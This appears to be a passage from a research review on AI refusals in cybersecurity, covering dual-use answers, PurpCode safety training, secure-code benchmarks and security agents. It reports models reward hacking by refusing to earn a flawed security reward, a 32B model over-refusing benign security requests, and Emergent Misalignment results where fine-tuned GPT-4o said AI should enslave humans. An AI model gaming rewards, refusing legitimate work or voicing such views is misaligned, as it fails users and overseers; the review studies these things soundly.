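The usual reply to this objection is that an overview is better than a refusal, and that a model that can't tell who is asking should limit the damage it might do. The first claim is hard to dispute, since an administrator deciding whether to take a server offline may need only an explanation and a patch number, and a refusal would give her neither. The second claim depends on whether leaving out the details makes an answer safe.

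Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found in *OpenSafeIntent* that keeping an answer high-level often doesn't make it safe. They wrote 115 tasks in benign, dual-use and malicious versions and gave them to 20 models. A Claude model judged 58% of the high-level answers to dual-use requests unsafe, compared with 52% of the direct answers. When the tested models turned the request into a safer task and answered that one concretely, it judged 19% of the answers unsafe.

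Uppaal and colleagues suggest that an abstract answer can still reveal a useful mechanism or weak point. This is plausible in security, where a skilled attacker may need to know only which input the server fails to check. If they are right, the advice on detection and patching could be both the safest part of the answer about the web server and the most useful to a defender.

These percentages don't show that high-level answers are as dangerous as direct ones, because the models may have been more likely to give high-level answers to the riskiest requests. Cybersecurity was also only one of seven subjects. Judging dual-use answers is difficult too. On a severity scale from 0 to 3, the Claude model's ratings differed from people's by 0.78 points on average, while individual annotators differed from the others by 0.56.

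The experiment also gives some evidence that safe answers can be useful. When a model answered both the benign and the dual-use versions of a task safely, its answer to the dual-use version scored only 0.04 lower for helpfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1. But a language model gave those scores too, and it may rate a well-organised overview higher than an analyst would.

The wording of a request still affects whether models answer safely, despite the shift from judging requests to judging answers. Given five wordings of the same dual-use request, models answered all five safely in 53% of cases and gave a mix of safe and unsafe answers in 25%. After giving unsafe detail, GPT-5.4, one of the models with safe-completion training, often recognised when asked separately that the request called for a limited answer.

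### Adding alternatives to refusals

In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) try to make refusals more constructive without retraining the model. They add two directions to the model's internal activations while it writes. One pushes the model towards refusing. The other comes from comparing refusals that explain the danger and suggest an alternative with refusals that do neither. They add these directions only when the model's activations already lean towards refusal.

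The push to refuse fades as the answer goes on, while the push towards an alternative grows. At token i of a maximum T, their strengths are

a(1 − √(i/T)) and b(1 + √(i/T))

For Llama 3.1 8B, the team set a to 1.5, b to 1.0 and T to 512. The strengths therefore start at 1.5 and 1.0, reach 0.75 and 1.5 after 128 tokens, and would end at 0 and 2.0.

On harmful requests, the method raised the share of Llama's responses that offered a safe alternative from 22% to 61%, but it also raised the share that offered an unsafe one from about 2% to 13%. Qwen2.5 7B already offered safe alternatives 84% of the time, and the method barely changed that. Llama's scores on harmless questions and mathematics stayed about the same.

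Kwon and colleagues report no separate results for cybersecurity, and they tested alternatives on harmful requests rather than dual-use ones. A defender whose legitimate request triggers the mechanism would probably still be refused, but with a suggestion attached. A detection rule could be a useful suggestion, but telling a defender to consult a professional would not help, because she already is one.

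### Evidence from working defenders

None of these studies gave security staff real tasks and measured how many they finished. A good test would ask staff to confirm a patch or write a detection rule after a model gave them full answers, high-level answers or refusals. It would also record how long they took, because an overview might save an expert an hour but leave a beginner stuck.

The nearest evidence comes from practitioners with access to less restricted models. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* reports OpenAI's figures on how often its models complete advanced requests, such as building exploit chains or bypassing authentication. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests with its standard safeguards and 2.0% for approved users with the system's cyber filters removed, so nearly all the withholding on these tasks comes from the model itself. GPT-5.6-Cyber,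 a version trained to do security research and refuse less, completed 95.0%.

Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security company SpecterOps, supported OpenAI's account as a user, saying the specialised model had finished work in under a day that older models had left unresolved for weeks. His company was a named early partner. The model also had extra training in finding and exploiting flaws, so fuller answers may not be the only reason for the improvement. Still, his account suggests that for specialist vulnerability research, a general explanation is a poor substitute for a model that does the work.

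## What does it cost to teach a model to refuse harmful coding requests?

A model can learn to refuse harmful coding requests with almost no loss of usefulness. In the best-documented case, a model with 14 billion parameters answered more benign security requests after this training than before, and solved about as many coding problems. But the training also rewarded useful answers, and the model already refused nearly all the harmful requests in the main test before the training. Halfway through the same training, a 32-billion-parameter model failed to answer more than a third of benign security requests, a problem that most tests of malicious coding requests would not have detected.

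### Why refusals may not carry over to code

A model that has learned from ordinary conversation to refuse questions about ransomware may still comply when a programmer asks for a function that encrypts other people's files. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a general explanation called mismatched generalisation. Safety training covers fewer kinds of input than the model can understand, so there are some requests the model hasn't learned to refuse.

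In an unpublished test by Young and Moody, coding models refused to give harmful explanations more often than they refused to write the matching code, which fits this account. An older result in their review also fits. On RMCBench, a 2024 set of 473 requests for malicious code, 11 models refused 40% of the requests written in plain language but only 12% of those that supplied code to work on. On RedCode, another set in the review, coding agents instead refused risky instructions less often when the instructions were in plain language than when they were in code. Refusals evidently depend on the form of a request, but using code doesn't always make them less likely.

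These models are old. The recent Claude models described earlier refuse about nine in ten malicious requests in Anthropic's coding tool, so the problem is probably smaller for the leading commercial models.

The usual remedy is to add malicious coding requests to the safety data. *MOCHA* does this for requests whose harmful purpose only becomes clear over several conversation turns. According to Young and Moody, fine-tuning on its roughly 10,000 training examples raised rejection rates by up to 36% on its own test and up to 32.4% on external tests, without lowering scores on HumanEval+ or MBPP+.

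### Learning the rules

*PurpCode* gives the fullest account of the training and its side effects. A team at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign wanted a model that both refuses malicious requests and writes secure code. The team started from two Qwen2.5 chat variants that Alibaba had already tuned, so the side effects it measured are in addition to any from Alibaba's tuning.

The first stage, rule learning, begins with the model answering each prompt eight times. The prompt comes with long instructions that list what the model may and may not provide, and notes on the security flaws that the request could lead to. Each response contains a safety analysis followed by an answer. Automated checks reject bad responses, and the team keeps one that passes, if any do.

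The team then fine-tunes the model on the prompt and the response, replacing the long instructions with a short reminder so that the model has to recall the relevant rules itself. For example, if a user wants a program that loads a settings file, the model should note in its analysis that the file could contain something dangerous and choose the library's safe loading function. The team based its recipe on deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method for teaching safety rules, which also requires the model to recall the rules itself.

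The rules forbid any code that "could enable" malicious activity, which could easily include a port scanner. They also forbid showing insecure code, even as a teaching example, and explaining how to identify vulnerabilities in code. A security instructor would find a model that followed these rules frustrating. But the rules do allow general explanations of security, and the model should still help with the safe part of a mixed request.

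The training data includes a lot of ordinary work:

| Prompts | Rule learning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that tend to produce insecure code | 12,000 | 78,000 |
| Requests for malicious help | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Ordinary coding problems | 8,000 | 46,000 |
| Basic security questions | 4,000 | 11,000 |

Coding problems and security questions make up 38% of the prompts in the first stage and 40% in the second. In the *Safety Tax* experiment, which greatly lowered mathematics scores, every example was a harmful request.

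### A reward for writing nothing

The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO, and the check on each response depends on the type of prompt. For a coding problem, the trainer runs the program against tests. For a malicious request, a language model checks the response for harmful code or usable instructions. For a basic security question, the response passes if the team's refusal judge, described earlier, labels it "appropriate". For requests that tend to produce insecure code, a static analyser inspects the code for known flaws without running it.

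At first, a response earned a reward of 1 if it passed every check and 0 otherwise. This made the reward for secure coding flawed, because the analyser can't find a problem in a response that contains no code, so a refusal counted as perfectly secure. *PurpCode* reports that models learned to exploit this flaw. This is called reward hacking, because the model earns the reward without doing the task. The flaw affected 78,000 of the 143,000 prompts in this stage.

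The team's fix was to give the full reward only to responses that contain code and pass the analyser. A refusal without code earns 0.8, and insecure code still earns nothing. The team still rewards refusals because some of these prompts should be refused, and because it considers refusing better than writing vulnerable code.

A reward of 0.8 sounds nearly as good as 1, but GRPO can turn the small difference into a strong push. It computes an advantage for each response, which determines how much training encourages it:

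advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here are two invented groups of four responses:

| Group | Advantage of a refusal, original reward | Advantage of a refusal, with the fix |
|---|---|---|
| One secure program, two refusals, one insecure program | +0.58 | +0.39 |
| Three secure programs, one refusal | 0 | −1.73 |

Before the fix, all four responses in the second group earned 1, so the model learned nothing from them. With the fix, training strongly discourages the refusal in that group. In the first group, training still encourages refusing, but less than writing secure code, which gets +0.91.

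The fix therefore works best once the model writes secure code reliably. If a fraction q of its programs for a prompt would pass the analyser, writing code gets an average reward of q, so refusing gets a higher reward whenever q is below 0.8. After rule learning, the 14B model's code was secure about 68% of the time on one of Meta's tests. If the training prompts were about as hard, refusing would have gotten a higher reward on many of them at first.

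In one example from the paper, a user asks for a function that sends an email and tells the model to leave out security measures. The model refuses, which this reward allows. A secure email function would probably have been more useful, and it would have earned the full reward.

What must have held refusals down is the rest of the data. On the 57,000 coding problems and security questions, a refusal earns nothing.

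### The results at 14 billion parameters

The team compared its 14B model with the starting model and with versions of that starting model produced by two rival methods, ProSec and SafeCoder. All figures are percentages. PHTest, like XSTest, consists of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

| Test | Starting model | After rule learning | After reinforcement learning | ProSec | SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
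| Meta's benign security requests answered | 90.1 | 93.9 | 97.9 | 94.3 | 26.3 |
| XSTest answered | 86.8 | 93.4 | 96.8 | 87.2 | 23.2 |
| PHTest answered | 90.6 | 97.4 | 98.7 | 93.6 | 15.1 |
| HumanEval+ | 79.9 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.3 | 48.8 |
| MBPP+ | 68.5 | 64.0 | 66.4 | 70.9 | 59.0 |
| Safe responses to Meta's attack requests | 99.1 | 99.1 | 96.2 | 82.5 | 99.5 |

The full training reduced false refusals on all three tests. On Meta's 750 benign requests, the number the model failed to answer fell from about 74 to 16. Some of the new answers may be partial, because the model has learned to help with only the safe part of a request and the judge can still label such an answer "appropriate". The team also used the same kind of judge to reward the model during training, so the model may have learned to write answers that this judge rates highly.

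The model's coding performance changed little. It solved about four more HumanEval+ problems than before and about eight fewer MBPP+ problems, and both changes are within sampling error. These results show only a net effect, because the model also trained on 46,000 coding problems during reinforcement learning, which could have offset damage from the safety prompts.

The last row is the main reason for caution, because the starting model already responded safely to 99.1% of the attack requests and had almost no room to improve on this test. After training, its score fell slightly to 96.2%. *PurpCode* attributes this to randomness, which is plausible, since a second version of the model scored 99.2%. On harder conversations, which rival university teams had written to break an earlier model, safe responses rose from 96.1% to 96.8%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training can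 make a cautious model less overcautious, but much weaker evidence that a permissive model can learn to refuse without side effects.

ProSec had the best score on MBPP+ and almost the best on HumanEval+, but its model helped with far more of the attack requests. ProSec's developers designed it to make code more secure, so it isn't surprising that the model refused less often.

SafeCoder's results are harder to explain because it trains a model on secure and insecure versions of programs and isn't meant to teach refusal. Some of the apparent refusals may have been muddled answers. But the model still gave relevant replies in 97.6% of 624 ordinary conversations about security, so it could discuss the subject coherently, and many of the apparent refusals may be real.

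The *PurpCode* team trained the SafeCoder model itself, and SafeCoder's own developers might have got different results. One of ProSec's developers helped the team set up the ProSec comparison, but the paper credits nobody from SafeCoder with similar help. A badly chosen training setting could do this much damage. The 26.3% comes from one retraining by a competitor, so we shouldn't treat it as typical of the method.

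### Heavy refusal after the first stage

The 32B model followed a very different path to a similar result:

| Test | Starting model | After rule learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's benign security requests answered | 84.4 | 62.5 | 92.7 |
| XSTest answered | 95.2 | 93.2 | 98.0 |
| HumanEval+ | 83.5 | 81.1 | 83.5 |
| MBPP+ | 75.1 | 74.9 | 74.1 |
| Safe responses to Meta's attack requests | 98.0 | 99.9 | 99.2 |

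After rule learning, the model failed to answer about 281 of the 750 benign security requests, up from 117. Its coding scores hardly changed, so it was declining requests it could still answer. The problem was mostly limited to security, since the model's XSTest score fell by only 2 points. The benefit was that the model responded safely to 19 more of the 1,000 attack requests.

*PurpCode* reports this over-refusal but doesn't explain it. The larger model may have learned the strict rules more thoroughly and applied them to any request that looked like an attack. But the smaller model was trained with the same recipe and refused less, and the paper reports only one run at each size, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

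The result suggests that including benign prompts in the training data doesn't always prevent over-refusal. They made up 38% of the rule-learning data, and the 32B model still became much too cautious. This kind of fine-tuning shows a model good answers but gives it no feedback on its own mistaken refusals. Reinforcement learning provides that feedback, because the model writes its own responses and gets no reward when it refuses a question it should have answered. This is probably why the second stage corrected the excess caution.

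That explanation would be stronger if the team had also trained a model without the benign prompts, or without the check for false refusals. The best direct evidence that benign prompts help is the experiment by Liu and colleagues described earlier, in which adding harmless requests made one model refuse less. Together, the two studies suggest that developers should train on benign requests that resemble harmful ones and reward the model for answering them.

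The rule-learning stage still seems necessary. *PurpCode* reports that reinforcement learning alone was ineffective in a preliminary experiment because the starting model couldn't produce good enough safety reasoning to learn from.

Small training details can matter as much as the overall design. GRPO provides no training signal from a prompt when all the responses earn the same reward, so the team adjusts how many prompts it draws at each step to get enough useful ones. When the team instead chose prompts with an existing method, DAPO, the 14B model answered 93.5% of Meta's benign requests rather than 97.9%, and scored 78.7 on HumanEval+ rather than 82.4. That HumanEval+ gap is larger than the gain from the entire recipe. DAPO discarded 6,600 of the 43,500 useful prompts, which may explain the difference, but two training runs could also differ this much by chance.

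### Few malicious-code tests include benign requests

A developer who tested only for harmful compliance would have preferred the 32B model as it was after rule learning, when it responded safely to 99.9% of the attack requests. Most published sets of malicious coding prompts would encourage that choice. Young and Moody reviewed 13 of them in May 2026, and their descriptions mention a check on the benign side for only three:

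| Prompt set | Check on the benign side | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval | 750 benign security requests | Counts refusals by keyword |
| JailbreakBench | 100 benign requests matched to 100 harmful ones | Only about ten of the harmful requests concern malware or hacking |
| MOCHA | HumanEval+ and MBPP+ scores | Ordinary coding problems, not security requests |

Meta's CyberSecEval is the only one of the three benchmarks with a large set of benign security requests. If JailbreakBench's benign requests follow the same split as its harmful ones, about ten of them concern computing, so one refusal would change the refusal rate on benign computing requests by about 10 percentage points.

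The coding check for *MOCHA* can detect lost coding ability but would probably miss false refusals. For example, the 32B model scored 81.1 on HumanEval+ after rule learning, close to its starting score, but failed to answer 37.5% of benign security requests. *MOCHA*'s fine-tuning may not have caused false refusals, but steady coding scores can't rule them out.

One of the other sets, Scam2Prompt, could reward false refusals. Its 1,559 prompts look like normal developer requests and never state a harmful purpose. A model fails a prompt if its code contains a link to a scam website. Eleven commercial and open models produced such code, with rates between 12.7% and 43.8% across the newer ones. The best response is working code without the link, but a model that refused every request would get a perfect score.

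The review excludes false refusals from its scope. Its six recommendations for future prompt sets include clearer licences and better checks on how judges label refusals, but not a matching set of benign requests. That seems a serious omission, since a developer who trains a model on harmful prompts needs to know which benign requests it has also started to refuse.

### When a model refuses anything in an unusual format

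Testing benign requests in plain text may not be enough either. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues gave four small open models 100 harmful requests and 100 benign ones on similar themes, first in plain text and then with unusual characters replacing ordinary letters. The requests came from JailbreakBench and were general, not coding tasks. The table shows the percentage each model refused.

| Model | Plain, harmful | Plain, benign | Encoded, harmful | Encoded, benign |
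|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92 | 10 | 99 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92 | 11 | 91 | 30 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95 | 16 | 93 | 48 |
| Mistral 7B | 38 | 1 | 91 | 63 |

Llama refused harmful and benign encoded requests equally often, so its refusals no longer depended on what the user wanted. Testing only the harmful requests would have made it look like the safest of the four models. Qwen looked slightly less safe on those requests but still distinguished fairly well between harmful and benign ones.

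The researchers had put the encoded requests inside a template with a note that the text was encoded. To separate the template's effect from that of the unusual characters, they also tested the template with plain text inside it. The template accounted for most of the loss in ability to distinguish harmful requests from benign ones in two of the models, and the characters accounted for most of it in a third. The results also varied with the encoding, and with a different one, Llama refused 59% of the harmful requests and 41% of the benign ones.

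Further training can reduce refusals of benign requests without any visible improvement on harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues tested successive versions of one model as it went through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. Its refusal rate on harmful encoded requests fell from 99% to 94%, which could be chance. But the gap between its refusal rates on harmful and benign requests grew from 20 to 46 points, so its refusal rate on benign requests fell from about 79% to about 48%. Testing only harmful requests would have missed this improvement and suggested a slight loss of safety.

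Few ordinary users send encoded text, and the researchers take no position on whether models should refuse it. Security analysts, however, routinely paste in scrambled scripts and encoded data from suspicious files. If a model sees unusual formats only in harmful requests during training, it could learn to refuse because of the format itself. *PurpCode* created disguised versions of harmful requests for its training data but tested for false refusals only with ordinary text. Its model's score of 97.9% on Meta's benign requests therefore doesn't show whether the model would help an analyst with a scrambled script.

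## Does harmlessness alignment make the code a model writes more secure?

Harmlessness alignment probably doesn't make the code a model writes much more secure. Models that refuse almost all requests from attackers still write insecure code about a third of the time on one standard test. Training aimed directly at secure code helps more, although much of the improvement can disappear when the tests also check that the code works.

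### Refusing attackers and writing secure code

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that loads a settings file in YAML, a common text format. The request is harmless, so the model has no reason to refuse. It could load the file with either of these lines:

```
settings = yaml.load(file, Loader=yaml.Loader)
settings = yaml.safe_load(file)
```

Both lines work on an ordinary settings file, but the first also builds whatever Python objects the file describes, so an attacker who can edit the file can make the program run commands. The second accepts only plain data such as text, numbers and lists.

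Harmlessness training does little to make a model write the second line, because it mostly rewards recognising harmful requests. A person comparing the two answers without knowing the library might well rate them equally. A model could therefore refuse every request for ransomware and still write the first line for an honest user.

Some benefit could still carry over. A model that has learned to think about harm before answering might notice the danger in the file.

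### Comparisons of base and chat models

Models wrote insecure code before developers trained them to refuse harmful requests. In the 2021 Codex paper, Chen and colleagues asked Codex to create encryption keys and found that it often chose clearly insecure settings. Larger models did not reliably choose safer ones. In Meta's first CyberSecEval, from December 2023, models suggested vulnerable code about 30% of the time, and models that were better at coding tended to do so more often.

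Refusal training did not clearly stop models from writing insecure code. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues cite an early study in which about 40% of the programs from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, were vulnerable. They also cite a test of ChatGPT, which did have refusal training. Only 5 of its 21 programs were secure without further prompting. The two studies used different tasks, so comparing them can't show whether refusal training helped.

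*Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) compares base models with instruction-tuned versions on the same 60 security-sensitive tasks. The team fine-tuned six small models, had each version write 100 programs per task, and checked the programs with CodeQL, a static analyser. The table shows the percentage of programs that were secure. Its last column gives the results for SafeCoder, the team's own method.

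| Model | Base | Ordinary instruction tuning | With SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 55.6 | 62.9 | 92.1 |
| StarCoder-3B | 60.3 | 68.3 | 93.0 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 57.0 | 66.6 | 91.2 |
| Phi-2-2.7B | 67.1 | 69.9 | 90.9 |
| Llama2-7B | 55.8 | 59.2 | 89.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.5 | 63.1 | 89.6 |

Ordinary instruction tuning improved all six models, by 3 to 10 points. The team did not choose the tuning data to teach refusal, so the gains aren't good evidence for harmlessness training. Three models were tuned on coding exercises and gained 8.3 points on average. The other three were tuned on real conversations with OpenAI and Anthropic models, which may have included some refusals, and gained 4.6 on average. The two groups started from different base models, but if anything the difference suggests that practice with code helped more than exposure to a cautious assistant.

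### Models that refuse well don't write safer code

*PurpCode* tested several leading models from 2025 on secure coding. All of them responded safely to at least 96.8% of Meta's test prompts asking for help with attacks. The table shows the percentage of the time they wrote secure code.

| Model | CyberSecEval secure-code task | CodeLMSec | Hostile conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 64.5 | 67.6 | 53.6 |
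| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.9 | 64.1 | 57.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67.5 | 57.8 | 44.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.1 | 78.1 | 50.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.3 | 77.1 | 48.1 |
| PurpCode-32B | 80.8 | 94.8 | 77.6 |

OpenAI and Anthropic emphasise safety in training, while Alibaba has not documented the safety training of its Qwen3 models. Yet the two Qwen3 models did at least as well as o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on the first two tests. On the secure-code task, Qwen3-235B scored 4.4 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4. If the team used all 1,916 of Meta's prompts, the standard error of each score is about 1 point, so this lead is probably not due to chance.

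This doesn't show that harmlessness training has no effect on secure coding, because the models differ in many other ways and some may have had extensive safety training that is undocumented. The shared safety prompt in *PurpCode* may also have helped some models more than others. In *Broken by Default* (2026), a prompt asking for secure code lowered the average share of vulnerable programs across five models from 64.8% to 60.8%. The share fell by 8 points for GPT-4o but rose slightly for Llama 3.3 70B. Differences of that size could change the order of the models in the table.

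o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 beat both Qwen3 models only on the hostile conversations, which came from the rival university teams. Harmlessness training would plausibly help here because the user, unlike the YAML user, is trying to get a bad result.

PurpCode-32B did best on all three tests, but its training used CodeGuru, the same code analyser that scored the first and third. Its high score on CodeLMSec is more convincing because that test uses CodeQL instead.

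### Training a model to write secure code

SafeCoder adds security examples to ordinary instruction tuning. To collect them, Jingxuan He and colleagues searched 145 million public code changes for vulnerability fixes. A keyword search narrowed these to 150,000 candidates, and CodeQL confirmed 1,211 as fixes. The team kept 465 after balancing and cleaning the data, then combined them with an existing dataset to get 1,268 examples.

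Each example has an instruction and two programs that do the same job, one secure and one insecure. In one example, both programs create a key for RSA encryption, but the secure one uses 2,048 bits and the insecure one 1,024, which is too short. Training concentrates on the tokens that differ between the programs, about 9% of the total. Across those tokens, it minimises the sum of

−log P(secure token) and −log(1 − P(insecure token))

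The first term makes "2048" more likely, the second makes "1024" less likely, and both improve security. Without the second term, the share of secure programs fell from 92.1% to 87.0% for StarCoder-1B and from 90.9% to 79.0% for Phi-2.

SafeCoder raised the share of secure programs to about 90% in all six models, and their HumanEval scores were only 0.9 to 2.7 points lower than with ordinary instruction tuning. However, the test suited the method, because the team chose 42 of the 60 tasks to match the kinds of flaws and languages in its training data, and used CodeQL both to verify the training examples and to score the results. On kinds of flaws that weren't in the training data, Mistral-7B's share of secure programs rose from 57.7% to 67.4%, but the other three models tested got worse or gained about a point.

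*ProSec* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method for chat models that have already finished their other training. A language model rewrites ordinary programming exercises so that the answers are likely to contain a particular flaw. The chat model answers them, and an analyser picks out the vulnerable programs. The chat model then gets a description of each flaw and tries to fix it. Finally, preference training teaches the chat model to favour the fixed program over the vulnerable one.

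This works because models can often fix a flaw once someone points it out, even if they don't avoid it by default.

ProSec also trains on ordinary requests, for which it favours normal code over the security fix. Otherwise the model might add security measures where they don't belong. For example, code that makes text safe to display on a web page could garble the same text in a terminal.

ProSec reduced the share of vulnerable code from 50.6% to 33.5% for Phi-3-mini and from 52.0% to 26.0% for the 7B Code Llama chat model. Training the same models on SafeCoder's data reduced it only to 44.7% and 40.3%. ProSec also slightly raised the models' scores on coding tests. But a developer could get similar security without training by running an analyser and asking the model to fix the problems the analyser finds, though the user has to wait. On a smaller test, up to five rounds of this reduced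 Phi-3-mini's share of vulnerable code to 26.3%, compared with 25.0% for ProSec, and up to ten rounds reduced it to 19.4%.

Training can also make a model's code more secure while making the model refuse less often. When *PurpCode* applied ProSec to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of secure code on Meta's task rose from 64.9% to 75.5%, but the model became much more willing to help with attacks.

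Researchers still disagree about the best training data. *Secure-Instruct* (2025) reports better results than SafeCoder, and reports that CodeLlama-7B improved more when trained on secure programs alone than on secure and vulnerable programs together. This seems to conflict with He and colleagues' finding that penalising insecure code helps, but the two methods use vulnerable examples differently.

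### Why the code also has to work

A low vulnerability rate doesn't show that a model writes useful code, since even an empty program has no vulnerabilities. A developer who measured only vulnerabilities would have chosen the model that Xu and colleagues trained with only a tenth of their ordinary training pairs. Its rate of vulnerable code fell to about 6%, but its coding score fell from around 43% before training to between 12% and 15%.

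Code analysers also miss many flaws. De Moura and colleagues describe a check of Copilot's code in which CodeQL found the expected flaw in 18% of programs and manual inspection found it in 74%.

Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025) designed *CWEval* to avoid both problems. It has 119 short tasks in five languages, none of which mentions security. For each answer, one set of tests checks that the program works and another attacks it while it runs. A program gets full credit only if it passes both. The *PurpCode* team used the Python tasks to compare training methods on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model:

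| Test (%) | Starting model | SafeCoder | ProSec | PurpCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLMSec, secure | 39.6 | 97.9 | 52.1 | 98.4 |
| CyberSecEval task, secure | 64.9 | 74.4 | 75.5 | 76.6 |
| CWEval Python, working and secure | 48 | 20 | 56 | 52 |

SafeCoder looks nearly perfect on CodeLMSec but does much worse than the starting model on CWEval. *PurpCode* attributes much of SafeCoder's apparent security to refusals.

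CWEval's Python set almost certainly has 25 tasks, because every CWEval score in *PurpCode* is a multiple of 4% and the benchmark averages about 22 tasks per language (119 in total, minus 11 on memory errors in C). With one answer per task, the starting model solved 12, SafeCoder 5, ProSec 14 and PurpCode 13. ProSec's gain of two tasks and PurpCode's gain of one are too small to be meaningful. SafeCoder's loss of seven tasks, or 28 points, is probably real because it is more than twice the standard error of about 13 points.

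Peng and colleagues found a similar loss across all 119 tasks with a CodeLlama-7B model that SafeCoder's developers released, so the *PurpCode* team's retraining can't be the whole explanation. The share of programs that worked fell from 30.8% with the base model to 15.4% with the released model, and the share that both worked and were secure fell from 13.8% to 7.4%. Among the programs that worked, the secure share hardly changed, from 45% to 48%.

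Peng and colleagues suggest that the model learned to avoid security-sensitive code altogether. The prompt format may also have contributed, because CWEval gives the model an unfinished source file to complete.

### How secure is code from 2026 models?

Newer models write more secure code, but a developer's reputation for safety doesn't predict code security well. De Moura and colleagues ran CWEval on 32 models from seven families, with 100 answers per task. They measured the gap between the share of programs that worked and the share that were also secure. For OpenAI's largest models, the gap fell from about 31 points for GPT-4o to about 10 for GPT-5, but was 13 for the newest, GPT-5.6 Sol. For Google's models, it fell only from 31 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

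Gemini's code became much more secure, but its share of working programs rose almost as fast, from 69% to 94%. Among the newest large models in each family, OpenAI's had the narrowest gap between working and secure code and Google's had the widest, although both companies train their models to refuse harmful requests. The open-weight families fell in between.

Some flaws appear in nearly every model. Models rarely write code that removes line breaks from a user's message before logging it, so an attacker can forge a log entry. Other flaws depend on the language's libraries. Among working programs that verify signed tokens, 73% of those in Go were insecure but only 4% of those in Python. The Python rate is low because the library requires the programmer to name the signing algorithm.

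Writing secure code is much harder in larger projects. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six coding agents on 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. The agents had to rebuild a missing function, file or larger part of a project from instructions that didn't mention security. Depending on the agent, the code worked in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but it was both working and secure in only 16.4% to 25.1%. Claude Fable 5 did best.

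Those rates probably overstate the problem in everyday code, because the benchmark uses places in real projects where human programmers had introduced a vulnerability, and it mostly favours the harder cases. Members of Alibaba's Qwen team co-wrote the benchmark and used a Qwen model to help build it, though that model ranked in the middle of those tested.

In BaxBench, models write complete server applications, and the ones that work are then attacked to test their security. According to *MACGen* (2026), the benchmark has 392 tasks, from 28 scenarios in 14 software frameworks. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports a small run with one framework, in which 26 of 28 applications worked and 17 of those were secure. Adding detailed security requirements raised the secure share of working applications from 65% to 86%. But fewer applications worked, so the number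 that were both working and secure rose only from 17 to 18.

### Training on insecure code can change other behaviour

Conversely, Betley, Tan and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. On eight open-ended questions unrelated to security, the resulting model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including some that said AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. The team had selected those questions, and the rate was lower on a wider set.

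In the control experiments, training on secure code didn't cause misalignment. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The flaws alone therefore weren't enough, and it seems to matter that the assistant was giving users insecure code without telling them. The team also trained a model to comply with harmful requests. It accepted far more of them than the insecure-code model but gave fewer misaligned answers to the open-ended questions, so the misalignment isn't just a tendency to refuse less.

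Ordinary models learn from a huge mixture of good and bad code, not from thousands of examples of an assistant hiding flaws, so sometimes writing an unsafe YAML loader doesn't mean a model is malicious. The experiment also gives no reason to avoid SafeCoder or ProSec, which use insecure programs as examples of what not to write. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to those eight questions and so had no room to improve, which means the experiment doesn't show that training on secure code makes a model more harmless.

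## Do models with fewer restrictions perform better as security agents?

Models with fewer restrictions don't reliably perform better as security agents. In the most direct comparison, copies of two Gemma 4 models altered to have fewer restrictions did better than the originals, but similar copies of a Qwen model and a Llama model didn't. The larger original Gemma model never refused, so refusals can't explain its low score. Refusals matter much more for some current commercial models. On one set of hacking challenges, Claude Fable 5 scored zero because its filter blocked every attempt.

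### Agents can fail without refusing

A security agent is a language model connected to a harness, a program that runs the commands the model chooses and returns the results. To confirm a flaw in a web application, the agent may have to read several files, start the application, send it a request and write up what happened. It could misread a file, call a tool in the wrong format or stop too early. A count of refusals would not include any of these failures.

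Jones and colleagues tested eight models on 20 web-security challenges and combined two results into a utility score:

utility = share of challenges solved × (1 − refusal rate)

Nemotron Super 120B refused only 3% of the time, but its utility was 2% because it solved almost nothing. The team attributes this to problems such as malformed tool calls rather than a lack of security knowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused more often, 13% of the time, and had the highest utility, 74%.

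A model can also refuse in one setup and comply in another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every challenge when a simple practice server appeared at a real website's address. It never refused in a more realistic version, where the vulnerable pages looked like part of a real website.

Refusal rates also depend on the harness. In *BountyBench* (2025), which tests agents on flaws in real software, OpenAI's o3 refused 14.1% of the time in the company's own coding tool and 0.37% in another harness. *BountyBench* attributes the higher rate to the coding tool's system prompt, which stressed safety. The other harness's prompt described the model as a security expert working on a bug bounty.

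Some models neither refuse a security task nor fully attempt it. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) notes that models given a capture-the-flag challenge sometimes described the steps in general terms instead of using their tools. It suggests that safety fine-tuning may be the cause, but a model that lacked the skill to use the tools might do the same.

### Original models and less-restricted derivatives

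Third parties publish copies of open models altered to refuse less, called less-restricted derivatives here. If a derivative did better than its original on the same tasks, safety training might be reducing the original's performance. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, University College London, May 2026) makes this comparison for four pairs of models.

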